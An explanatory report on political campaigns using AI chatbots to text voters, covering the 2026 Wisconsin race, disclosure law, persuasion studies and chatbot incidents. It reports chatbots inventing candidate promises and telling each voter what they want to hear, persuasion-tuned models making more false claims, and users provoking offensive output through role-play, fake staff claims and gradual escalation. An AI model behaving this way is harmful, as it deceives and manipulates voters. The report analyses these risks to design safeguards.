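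Convos detects sentiment in replies and prioritizes urgent conversations, according to a summary of Carroll's interview on the podcast Tech Talks Daily. A campaign should check what counts as urgent, because a polite question about a polling place an hour before the polls close needs an answer sooner than an angry message about taxes.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee, hired Convos before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, a judge and former Democratic legislator. The committee had raised $5 million the year before to support three justices in Pennsylvania. Its co-founder Joe Bachman wanted a chatbot because most Wisconsin residents were still undecided less than two months before the election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with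 AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

The committee texted people across the state whom it had identified as undecided. In one message, it introduced the sender as a virtual assistant, asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's "record and why it matters," and invited replies at any time before Election Day. Taylor won easily, which gave liberals a 5–2 majority on the court. Her margin makes it unlikely that the chatbot decided the race.

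Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that the chatbot relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts. Deseret News describes this material as Taylor's voting history, her policy positions, and election details that voters asked about. Carroll contrasted the chatbot with ChatGPT and Gemini, which use language models to create new content. The contrast is misleading if it suggests that Convos's system doesn't generate text. The restriction applies to the system's sources, and a model can still make mistakes when it writes from good sources.

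Defend Our Courts, not Taylor, chose this material. Her spokesperson said the campaign couldn't control outside groups and advised voters to "independently examine" the candidates. So a voter who asked about Taylor's views got a supporter's version of them. If the chatbot had invented a promise, she might have had to answer for a conversation her campaign never saw. That would be especially awkward for a judge, because judicial candidates aren't supposed to promise how they will rule. Neither news outlet reports any check of the chatbot's answers, so we can't tell from this case how accurate they were.

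The size of the program is also uncertain. Secondary reports give figures of 1,172,587 voters, 21,316 conversations and a cost of about $84,000. The number of voters matches Wisconsin Public Radio's figure of more than 1.1 million. But the committee told the station only that over 10,000 people had responded, and Deseret News reports only that there were more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

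Both figures could be accurate, since 21,316 is more than 10,000, but a company with something to sell would normally cite the larger one. The lower figure may be an early count that people kept repeating, or it may leave out part of the program. The figures could also measure different things, since a voter who came back with another question might count as two conversations. Neither outlet explains the difference, so it is safer to treat 10,000 as a minimum and 21,316 as unconfirmed. Neither outlet confirms the cost.

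Using $84,000 and 1,172,587 voters, the program cost about 7 cents per voter texted. The other results depend on which count is right:

| | 21,316 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per 100 voters texted | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Cost per conversation | $3.94 | $8.40 |

At $20 an hour, $3.94 would pay a person for about 12 minutes, long enough for a short text exchange, so the chatbot wasn't obviously cheaper per conversation. However, much of the cost probably came from sending more than a million texts, which a human team would also have had to pay for.

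The low response rate also weakens the argument that only AI can handle the volume. At the Wisconsin rates, the campaign of 100,000 texts that Missey imagined in Campaigns & Elections would get about 850 to 1,800 replies instead of 20,000. Answering 1,800 people at five minutes each would take 150 hours, which ten committed volunteers could manage in a couple of weeks. Wisconsin may not be unusual. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political gave NPR a much higher response rate, but his firm's totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations work out to about one conversation per 100 texts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one person can receive many texts.

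Dietram Scheufele, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who studies how technology changes communication, called campaign chatbots a "slippery slope." He told Wisconsin Public Radio that people could always spread misinformation, but that doing it at scale and almost in real time used to be very difficult. Judging by the Wisconsin numbers, a dishonest campaign would still reach far more people with the opening text than with the conversations. A false opening text is also easier to catch, because any of its million recipients can show it to a reporter.

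### Questions about where, when and how to vote

The Wisconsin chatbot presumably answered some questions about voting, since its material included election details. Tests of consumer chatbots give campaigns good reason to be stricter with these questions than with questions about the candidate.

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested five leading models with the help of election officials. About half of the answers were inaccurate, and more than a third were incomplete or harmful. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that Meta's Llama 2 told Californians they could vote by text message, and that none of the five models correctly stated that Texas law bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. Associated Press' *Chatbot info on U.S. elections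 is inaccurate, misleading* (2024) reported that some chatbots sent voters to polling places that didn't exist. The project's report, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), warned that hundreds of small mistakes could together make voting seem so complicated that people give up.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones do much better. States United found some factual errors in 497 answers it collected from ChatGPT and Google in six states in September and October 2025, but none in the 402 it collected in three states the following January and February. The later result makes Google look slightly more accurate than it should, because around 2 February Google began to replace many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong.

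Other tests from 2026, including the one that de la Fuente and colleagues ran in June, found more mistakes. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of chatbot answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Its study covered election news as well as voting rules, and news changes faster and offers more chances for error. The day before the midterms, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

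All of these tests covered consumer products. A campaign's chatbot could be more accurate if it had the current rules for one state, or less accurate if its only voting information came from a flyer for the primary.

A campaign can either let the chatbot answer such questions or send voters to an official page. Letting it answer is more convenient because voters get a reply in the same conversation and don't have to search a government website. Some people also won't open a link in a political text. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter, told NPR that she sometimes gets five such messages a day and can't tell who sends them.

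The case for an official page is that the office that sets a deadline also publishes it, so changes appear there first. States United concedes that these sites vary in quality and that officials sometimes update them, but no other source has the same legal responsibility for accuracy. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on it*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly advised AI companies to connect people in high-stakes situations directly to the most important sources.

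ChatGPT already does fairly well at referring voters to their state's election site when they ask where to vote. It mentioned the site in 88 percent of its answers about polling places, but in only 34 percent of its other answers. States United attributes the difference to AI companies not knowing where a voter lives, which means they have to refer the voter to a lookup tool. A campaign often has the voter's address from the voter file, but it would be a mistake for its chatbot to name the polling place directly. The phone number in the file may now belong to somebody else, and the county may have moved the polling place since the campaign last updated its data.

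A campaign should also send people elsewhere for a list of candidates. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, partly because Arizona had at least nine candidates and the field was still changing. A campaign's approved material is likely to be even less complete, since the campaign has little reason to mention anyone but its own candidate and perhaps one opponent.

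For nearly all voting questions, the official page is the better choice, and the safest way to direct voters there is to send a message that a person has written and checked instead of letting the language model reply. When a filter recognizes a question about registration, deadlines, polling places, mail ballots or identification, the system sends that message. It should include the election office's name and phone number as well as the link, so that a voter who distrusts the message can look up the office independently. It can also include facts that are the same for everyone in the race, such as the date of the election.

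This design prevents the model from inventing a deadline, but only if the filter recognizes the question. "I moved in August, am I still good?" is about registration, though it doesn't contain words like "register" or "deadline." The system could also send the wrong state's link if it relied on area codes, since many people keep their number when they move. Someone at the campaign also has to check regularly that every link still works.

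### Voters who go off topic

Ashley, an AI phone caller from the startup Civox, called voters in 2023 for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, and could hold a two-way conversation. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* describes a test in which Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

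This was a single test of a 2023 system, and current models make fewer mistakes. But the pattern is unsurprising, because a model has no approved passage to work from when a voter changes the subject. A campaign can have the chatbot decline to answer when no passage matches the question closely enough. If the threshold is too high, the chatbot will refuse even to return a greeting, and voters will feel they have reached an automated phone menu. One compromise is to allow small talk but block any factual claim that doesn't come from the approved material.

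Some people change the subject on purpose. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win told NPR he worried that they could provoke a chatbot into saying something horrific. An opponent's volunteer has a motive to try, since one screenshot may be enough to hurt the campaign. The volunteer could ask the chatbot to play a character, claim to be a staff member running a test, or get it to agree to a series of statements that each go slightly further than the last.

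Limiting a chatbot to approved material does little to prevent offensive statements, because a chatbot can make an offensive joke without getting any facts wrong. An output filter helps more, but it has to recognize statements that are offensive only in context, such as a "yes" to a terrible question.

Two other limits can reduce the damage. The campaign can have the chatbot speak as an assistant, as the one in Wisconsin did, instead of imitating the candidate. An offensive reply would still be embarrassing, but it wouldn't read like a quotation from the candidate. The campaign can also limit the length of a conversation. Santalucia told NPR that 10 to 20 percent of people who respond engage in 10 or more texts and that some have talked to his firm's agent for hours. Few voters need that long to learn a candidate's positions, so after perhaps 15 messages the chatbot could offer a call from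 a volunteer and stop. Vendors may resist this because they present long conversations as a sign of success.

Rifkin thinks the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for campaigns. He gave NPR no example of a campaign's chatbot saying anything horrific, and his objection applies much less to an assistant that discusses a few subjects briefly and declines the rest. But such an assistant is much less impressive than the product Carroll described to Deseret News, which lets voters "ask any question they have about the campaign." It is closer to a searchable list of frequently asked questions, which may be all that many campaigns need.

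### Promises the candidate never made

An invented promise is harder to detect than an offensive remark, and the voter doesn't have to provoke it. Bayar warned of such promises in the November article, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

The risk comes partly from voters asking for more detail than campaigns provide. A platform might promise to "make child care affordable," but a parent wants to know whether the candidate will vote for a particular tax credit. The model can easily write a reply that is more specific than the platform. Language models also tend to agree with users. The chatbot may therefore tell a parent who favors the credit that the candidate supports it and tell a neighbor who opposes it that the candidate does not, and the two are unlikely to compare replies.

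Telling the model not to make promises won't fully solve this, because much political language sounds like a promise. A list of forbidden words can't distinguish "she'll fight for working families," which commits the candidate to nothing, from "she'll vote for the credit," which commits her to a specific vote. A better filter compares each statement about the candidate with the approved passages and blocks any that go beyond them. It should check endorsements the same way. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him because of a Trump endorsement that the candidate didn't have.

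Carroll's offer to answer "in any language" also risks mistranslation. If the campaign approved its material only in English, the model translates it as it replies and can turn "supports" into "guarantees". A campaign that wants to text in Spanish or Hmong should have someone who speaks the language approve the main answers in advance.

### A conversation about identification and a data center

Suppose that in October 2026, a voter tells a Wisconsin Assembly candidate's chatbot that her driver's license expired in August and asks whether she can still use it to vote.

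A bad reply would be, "No, you'll need a current license or a passport." This is plausible but false, because Wisconsin accepts a driver's license that expired after the most recent general election, held in November 2024, so this voter can use hers. If she believes the chatbot and has no other identification, she might not vote.

If a Wisconsin voter asks whether an expired ID is valid for voting, a good reply would be, "Some expired IDs still count in Wisconsin. The Elections Commission's website lists them, and your municipal clerk can confirm yours." The link and the clerk's phone number would follow. A person would write this message beforehand, and the chatbot would only have to recognize the kind of question. The first sentence gives the voter a reason to check before giving up. The campaign could include the full rule, but the cutoff date changes after every general election, so an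 answer copied from 2024 would give the wrong date.

The voter then asks whether Hale supports the data center that a company wants to build outside town. Hale has never discussed it. The closest passage in the approved material is a line from a speech about lowering electric bills.

"Hale will oppose any data center that raises your electric bill" would be a bad reply because it turns a real goal into a commitment on a local dispute. A busy staff member reading the records could also easily miss it, because it sounds like something Hale might have said.

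A better reply would be, "I don't have a statement from Hale on that project. She wants lower electric bills, but I can't tell you how she'd vote on this. Would you like someone from the campaign to text you?" This wording leaves open whether Hale has a position. The chatbot can search only the approved material, and she may have answered the question at a forum the night before.

If the voter then asks, "So basically she's against it?", a chatbot that replies "Sounds like it!" has made the same promise, and a list of forbidden terms wouldn't catch it. The chatbot should instead repeat that it doesn't know and pass the question to a person.

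The person who receives that question may not know the answer either, but the campaign still learns something useful. Daniels said in Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* that her platform might have been much different if she had been able to listen to voters this way in earlier campaigns. If thirty people ask about the data center in a week, Hale should probably decide her position on it so her staff can add it to the approved material.

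## Telling voters that a machine is writing to them

Voters who ask Hale's chatbot about the data center may not realize that software is answering them or that the campaign is counting their questions. They might want to know that a machine is writing to them, whom it works for, that its purpose is to win votes, and that the campaign keeps and uses what they write.

Disclosure could change how a voter responds. Someone who knows that a machine wrote a text has more reason to check a deadline it mentions. If they also know that a campaign runs the machine, they can expect a flattering account of the candidate. And if they know that the campaign saves replies, they may not mention an illness or how their spouse votes. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter annoyed by political texts, told NPR that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other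 side of that."

A notice can easily disclose one of these facts and omit the others. The Wisconsin committee introduced its sender as a virtual assistant, but an invitation to ask about a judge's record sounds more like an offer of information than an appeal for votes. Carroll's July column includes no rule requiring a notice, although he has called for transparency elsewhere.

### What the law requires

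Neither North Dakota's nor California's statute requires campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant, although NPR reported in July that campaigns in both states must do so.

North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human" to carry the notice "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." But the law exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. A phone agent with a humanlike voice would therefore probably need the notice, while a chatbot that only texts probably wouldn't, even if it signed its messages with an invented volunteer's name. The law took effect on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications* (2025). *North Dakota*, a tracker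 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no other AI law for the state's elections.

California's law does cover written conversations, but it depends on intent. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to influence a vote with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. A campaign whose chatbot answers honestly but never mentions that it is a chatbot might not be breaking this law. Clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the campaign from liability, which is a good reason to disclose early, but the law sets no deadline. Because the law says "online", a campaign could also argue that it doesn't cover ordinary phone texts.

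A later California bill would have gone further by creating a separate duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, according to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

A New Jersey bill would require a chatbot that uses generative AI to give a clear notice before it delivers election information or describes a candidate's accomplishments, positions or qualifications, according to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). This rule fits campaign chatbots best because it covers nearly everything they do and doesn't require anyone to prove an intent to deceive. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) lists no action after 11 May, when the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, so it apparently wasn't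 law in time for the midterms.

Federal law is stricter about voices than about texts. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Campaigns therefore generally need recipients' consent before calling their cell phones with an AI voice. The call must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, but that identification doesn't reveal that the voice is AI-generated. The FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI in 2024, but the proposal isn't binding. Courts could also reject the ruling on voices, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act.

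The same Act restricts texts from automatic dialing systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text numbers from the voter file, so most of their AI texts probably escape the restriction. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act, a bill introduced only in July, would set transparency standards so that older people know when they are talking to a chatbot, according to *Senators Justice, Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), from Senator Jim Justice's office.

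In most of the country, then, a campaign could text voters with a chatbot in 2026 and decide for itself whether to tell them.

### How far a conversation can change minds

A notice that a chatbot is writing matters more if chatbots are persuasive, and in survey experiments they are. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people in three countries talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarizes the American part, which randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favoring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale, roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and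 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

These are points on a scale, not votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 7,000 people who discussed British policy issues or charitable giving by text without being told whether their partner was human. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. People who had chatted with AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who had chatted with canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

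Campaigns may not get the same results from texts. The AI in that study averaged 294 words per reply, which is too long for a text from a stranger. When the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by around 92 seconds, it did no better than debaters coached to compete with it. It still changed opinions, since those debaters moved people by nearly 10 points. But the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid for their time.

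AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. The follow-up didn't measure the effect over the first few weeks, the period that matters to a campaign texting voters in October.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on behavior such as signing real petitions. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the fact-heavy conversations that work best for changing opinions work less well for prompting political action. A chatbot designed to change opinions may therefore be poorly suited to increasing turnout.

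### Persuasion outside a survey

No randomized test of a campaign's own AI texts seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest study is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with a general-purpose assistant, run from summer into autumn. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one randomly chosen group got a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

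Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The quiet version failed mostly because it rarely had the chance to persuade. Forty percent of the people assigned to it never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts about economics to the home screen to encourage such conversations. The experiment therefore does not establish that AI persuades better when it is open about its aims. Its lesson for a campaign is that getting people to talk about the subject at all is the hard part.

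Vector Political's figures support the same conclusion. Its 2.5 million messages produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If 10 to 20 percent of those reached ten texts, only about 2,000 to 6,000 were roughly as long as the conversations tested in experiments.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and gets 1,000 conversations, about the rate in Wisconsin. If one conversation in 20 changed a vote, which is only a guess, the campaign would gain 50 votes. Ordinary campaign texts raise turnout by about a quarter of a percentage point, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. At that rate, texting the same list would bring out about 250 more voters, though some would vote for the opponent. On these numbers, the opening text could matter more than the conversations that follow.

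Hedrih (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a study of costs, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, which reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but adds that traditional methods currently scale better. Vendors, by contrast, advertise scale as the main attraction.

### Why persuasive chatbots make more false claims

The persuasion research also suggests that a campaign may have trouble making its chatbot both convincing and accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods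 increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate.

David Rand, who worked on both the Nature and Science studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. The likelier explanation is that the most persuasive chatbots provide the most information, and a model that has to keep producing claims will probably run out of solid ones and move on to weaker ones.

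The 2026 study with debaters and canvassers fits this explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 percent. The share of false claims that the people being persuaded heard had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

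A campaign can't rely on voters to catch a chatbot's errors, even if a notice tells them that a machine is writing. It also can't rely on telling the model to be truthful. In the Nature study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened despite explicit instructions to stay truthful, and connect it with imbalances in what the models "know." A Republican campaign's chatbot won't necessarily be less accurate, because good approved material could correct some of that imbalance, but the campaign has a particular reason to check.

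An accuracy rule should therefore limit what the campaign asks the chatbot to do. Telling it to be as persuasive as possible without saying anything false sets two goals that can conflict. An instruction to answer the question with one or two facts from the approved material reduces the need for further claims. The chatbot will probably be less persuasive this way, and a campaign that adopts the rule should accept that. Someone should also check accuracy again whenever a vendor changes the instructions to get better results, because this kind of change made the models in the Science study less reliable.

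The trade-off isn't inevitable. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Choosing a better model may therefore improve accuracy more than any wording of the instructions.

### Whether a notice defeats the purpose

Josh Justice of Peerly, who objects to chatbots that talk with voters, thinks a disclaimer "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing." The kind of texting Peerly offers began as a way for volunteers to reach voters one at a time. By that reasoning, a campaign that uses a chatbot must either hide it and deceive people who think a volunteer is writing, or disclose it and lose the personal contact that made texting worthwhile.

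Convos's answer is Andrew Missey's remark to Campaigns & Elections that some people talk longer when they know.

Justice gave NPR an ethical argument but no data, and Missey described his finding as anecdotal. People who reply after reading "I'm an AI" are the ones who don't mind talking to an AI, so their conversations might well be longer even if the notice had driven away twice as many others. Convos could settle this quite easily in a program the size of Wisconsin's by mentioning AI in a random half of the opening texts, mentioning it in the other half only once someone replies, and comparing the replies and opt-outs.

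Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) provide the best evidence on the dispute so far in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with on an important issue wanted to talk to them. They randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

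AI made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part. In the American sample, the gap was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. That is awkward for Justice, but the other results are a problem for Convos. Americans rated AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable, judged the organization behind it 0.55 points more harshly, and said they would be more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. A campaign could therefore get a good response rate while losing goodwill that its dashboard doesn't measure.

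In the United States, telling people that the aim was persuasion made outreach seem much more of a threat to their freedom to think for themselves, by 0.87 points, and 0.50 points less acceptable. It didn't clearly reduce willingness to talk there, though it did in Britain. A campaign's chatbot is biased by design, so revealing whom it works for may make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less convincing when people thought it was politically biased.

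The only hint in Missey's favor was that British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the idea of talking with AI. The American results leaned the same way but weren't statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, since someone who dreads arguing with a canvasser might not mind questioning a machine.

The study asked people to imagine being contacted, and they may react differently to a real text. It also compared a person with an openly identified chatbot. No group unknowingly talked to AI, so the results measure the penalty for using AI openly, not the penalty for adding a notice to a chatbot that a campaign will use anyway. A campaign that hides its chatbot may avoid the penalty until someone finds out. Some clients may have this in mind. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that clients aren't keen on going public, partly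 to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because it is unclear how the public will view the tool.

Whether Justice is right depends on which purpose he means. If the purpose is to change minds, a notice doesn't seem to defeat it. Participants in the Nature study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But if the purpose is for a voter to hear from a neighbor who cares enough to volunteer, a chatbot can't serve it, however persuasive it proves in experiments. A campaign can reasonably prefer volunteers for that reason alone.

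The case for disclosure holds whichever side of this argument is right. Voters who would be bothered to learn that they are talking to a machine have even more reason to want to be told.

### What happens to the replies

Campaign chatbots collect information as well as give it. According to NPR, campaigns use them to learn what each voter wants from their representatives, then shape later messages accordingly. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on voters' most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Santalucia called this listening "at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before."

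Counting replies is very different from keeping a file on each person. If thirty people ask Hale about a data center, her staff can use that number without knowing who they were. If one of them mentions that her husband has just lost his job at the power plant, the campaign could add that to her record in the voter file and send her messages about layoffs until November. The voter can't tell from the conversation which of these the campaign is doing. People who chat for hours, as a few apparently do with Vector's agent, will reveal much more than they would to a canvasser with forty more doors to knock on.

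The notices in the North Dakota and California laws identify the machine but don't cover what happens to the voter's answers, so a campaign has to make its own rule. It could keep counts of topics, record only what the voter would expect (that she supports Hale, or wants a yard sign), and leave out health, money and family unless she asks for help with them. It should also be able to delete a conversation when a voter asks. Some campaigns will find this too restrictive, because the personal details are what make the data valuable for targeting.

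### The Parsi campaign

Ace Parsi used an AI chatbot to text voters even though he had drafted a legislative proposal to block new data centers that lack local support. He told CBS News that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. But he was a Democrat running against Riley Moore, a well-financed incumbent in one of the most Republican states, according to The Intelligencer's *Ace Parsi wants to represent all West Virginians* (2026). Parsi explained that his campaign talked so much about making people feel "seen and listened to" that the chatbot seemed like another way to do it.

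Other candidates with similar doubts decided differently. The *People-First and Zero-AI Generation Commitment* from the Murphy Campaign for Congress in Virginia's 9th District promises that people will write and produce everything the campaign publishes.

Parsi's reasoning has some merit. A campaign with little money can't call everyone, and a voter who gets an answer from a chatbot may be better off than one who hears nothing. But software can only collect what voters write, and if nobody on the campaign reads it, voters wouldn't consider themselves listened to.

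A candidate like Parsi also has more to lose, whether or not the campaign discloses its use of AI. In the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people who saw AI as risky reacted more negatively to AI outreach, and many voters who like Parsi's stand on data centers probably see AI that way. A disclosure could put them off, but it would presumably be worse if they found out later that a candidate who distrusts AI had let them think they were texting with a volunteer.

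All four facts fit in one text. For Hale, it could read: "I'm an AI assistant for the Hale campaign, which wants your vote. We save replies to plan our campaign. What would you like to ask?" That is 131 characters, which leaves room in a standard 160-character message to tell people how to opt out. It is less charming than a greeting from a made-up volunteer and may get fewer replies. The chatbot should also confirm that it is an AI whenever asked, because a voter who comes back three weeks later may have forgotten the first message.

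## Checking the chatbot's answers and correcting mistakes

The replies a campaign saves are the only complete record of what its chatbot told voters. In his July column for Campaigns & Elections, Carroll asks for records that staff can review and for corrections when something goes wrong, but he doesn't describe how to keep those records or make those corrections. Campaigns have already released AI output that nobody in charge had approved, and they usually responded by deleting it.

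### AI output that nobody approved

On 22 October 2025, about 20 minutes into a debate between the candidates for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a two-minute AI-generated ad called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani," according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash* (2025). It showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands, followed by invented supporters, including pimps, drug dealers and a Black shoplifter in a keffiyeh. The campaign quickly deleted the ad, but a reporter uploaded it again. According to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With 'Racist' Imagery*, Cuomo's spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, said the video was an unfinished draft that hadn't gone through the normal legal process. He said a junior staffer had posted it by mistake and the campaign took it down five minutes later.

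The campaign is the only source for the story about the junior staffer. If it is true, the campaign had an approval process, but somebody could post without using it. Fleming's sample policy, which lets one named person approve AI content for outside use, wouldn't have prevented that unless the same person controlled the account. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the video was labeled as AI, so a disclosure rule wouldn't have helped either. Azzopardi's statement explains how the ad got out but not why the campaign had made it. Nine days later Cuomo released another AI ad, which showed a fake Mamdani trick-or-treating, according to OPB's *NYC mayoral candidates make final push ahead of Election Day* (2025).

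Campaigns can release AI-generated text the same way. In 2024 the campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff, Rochelle Bilal, removed more than 30 flattering "news" stories that a consultant had generated with ChatGPT, according to Dale and Swenson's *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT* (2024). Ala Stanford's congressional campaign, also in Philadelphia, had a smaller problem. After a reporter drew attention to an answer on a candidate questionnaire, her adviser Kellan White wrote on X that he had used Claude to shorten it and called this a mistake. Walsh quotes the post in *Ala Stanford's congressional campaign used AI to respond to a candidate questionnaire*. White's response was more useful to voters than a deleted page because he named himself and explained what the tool had done.

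The clearest chatbot failure of 2026 was ConnieChan.ai, a parody chatbot launched in August by State Senator Scott Wiener's congressional campaign in San Francisco. It posed as his opponent Connie Chan and mocked her record, with suggested prompts such as "Blocking Housing" (Barmann, 2026, *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot*). Critics said some replies used stereotypes about Chan, an immigrant from Hong Kong, including remarks about her accent and citizenship. Wiener accused her staff of flooding the chatbot with malicious questions, which his campaign said the chatbot had rejected. Chan denied that her campaign was responsible. Within days Wiener shut the chatbot down and apologized, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026).

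The campaign counted more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours, or about three a minute, so probably no one was approving the replies. A complete log could show whether the chatbot gave in to the hostile questions. David Evan Harris, a lecturer at UC Berkeley, told Axios that campaigns should expect offensive output and not just blame hostile users. He is right, because hostile users are also predictable, and a campaign can test the chatbot with similar questions before launch.

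### Why wrong answers in private texts are hard to find

No report has surfaced of a campaign's texting chatbot giving a voter false voting instructions in 2026. The closest case involved a chatbot on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign website in March 2024. When asked how to register to vote, it linked to Kennedy's We the People Party, according to Windows Report's *The chatbot used in Robert F. Kennedy Jr's campaign vanished*, which cites WIRED. A spokesperson for one of the technology suppliers told WIRED that the chatbot had given suitable answers with appropriate caveats in "limited testing". The chatbot was offline by that Sunday afternoon.

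Reporters could find Kennedy's error because anyone could open the website and ask the chatbot questions. The public could also use a New York City government chatbot that told businesses to break the law. The city first defended it, then added disclaimers and seemed to restrict the questions it would answer. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

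Each voter sees only their own conversation with a texting chatbot, and a voter turned away at the polls because of a wrong answer may blame the county or themselves. The campaign and its vendor hold all the conversations but have little reason to publish an error, and Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told NPR that clients already prefer to keep quiet about using these systems. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that campaign chatbots answered accurately. It isn't evidence of hidden errors either, and only somebody with access to the logs could check how accurate the answers were.

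### Testing before launch

A campaign can model its test on the 2024 study of consumer chatbots that Proof News helped run, in which expert raters judged each answer for accuracy, completeness, harm and bias. The raters faulted one answer's accuracy because it called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue" without mentioning that official reviews had upheld the result. A campaign's testers should also mark down an answer that is technically true but would mislead a voter.

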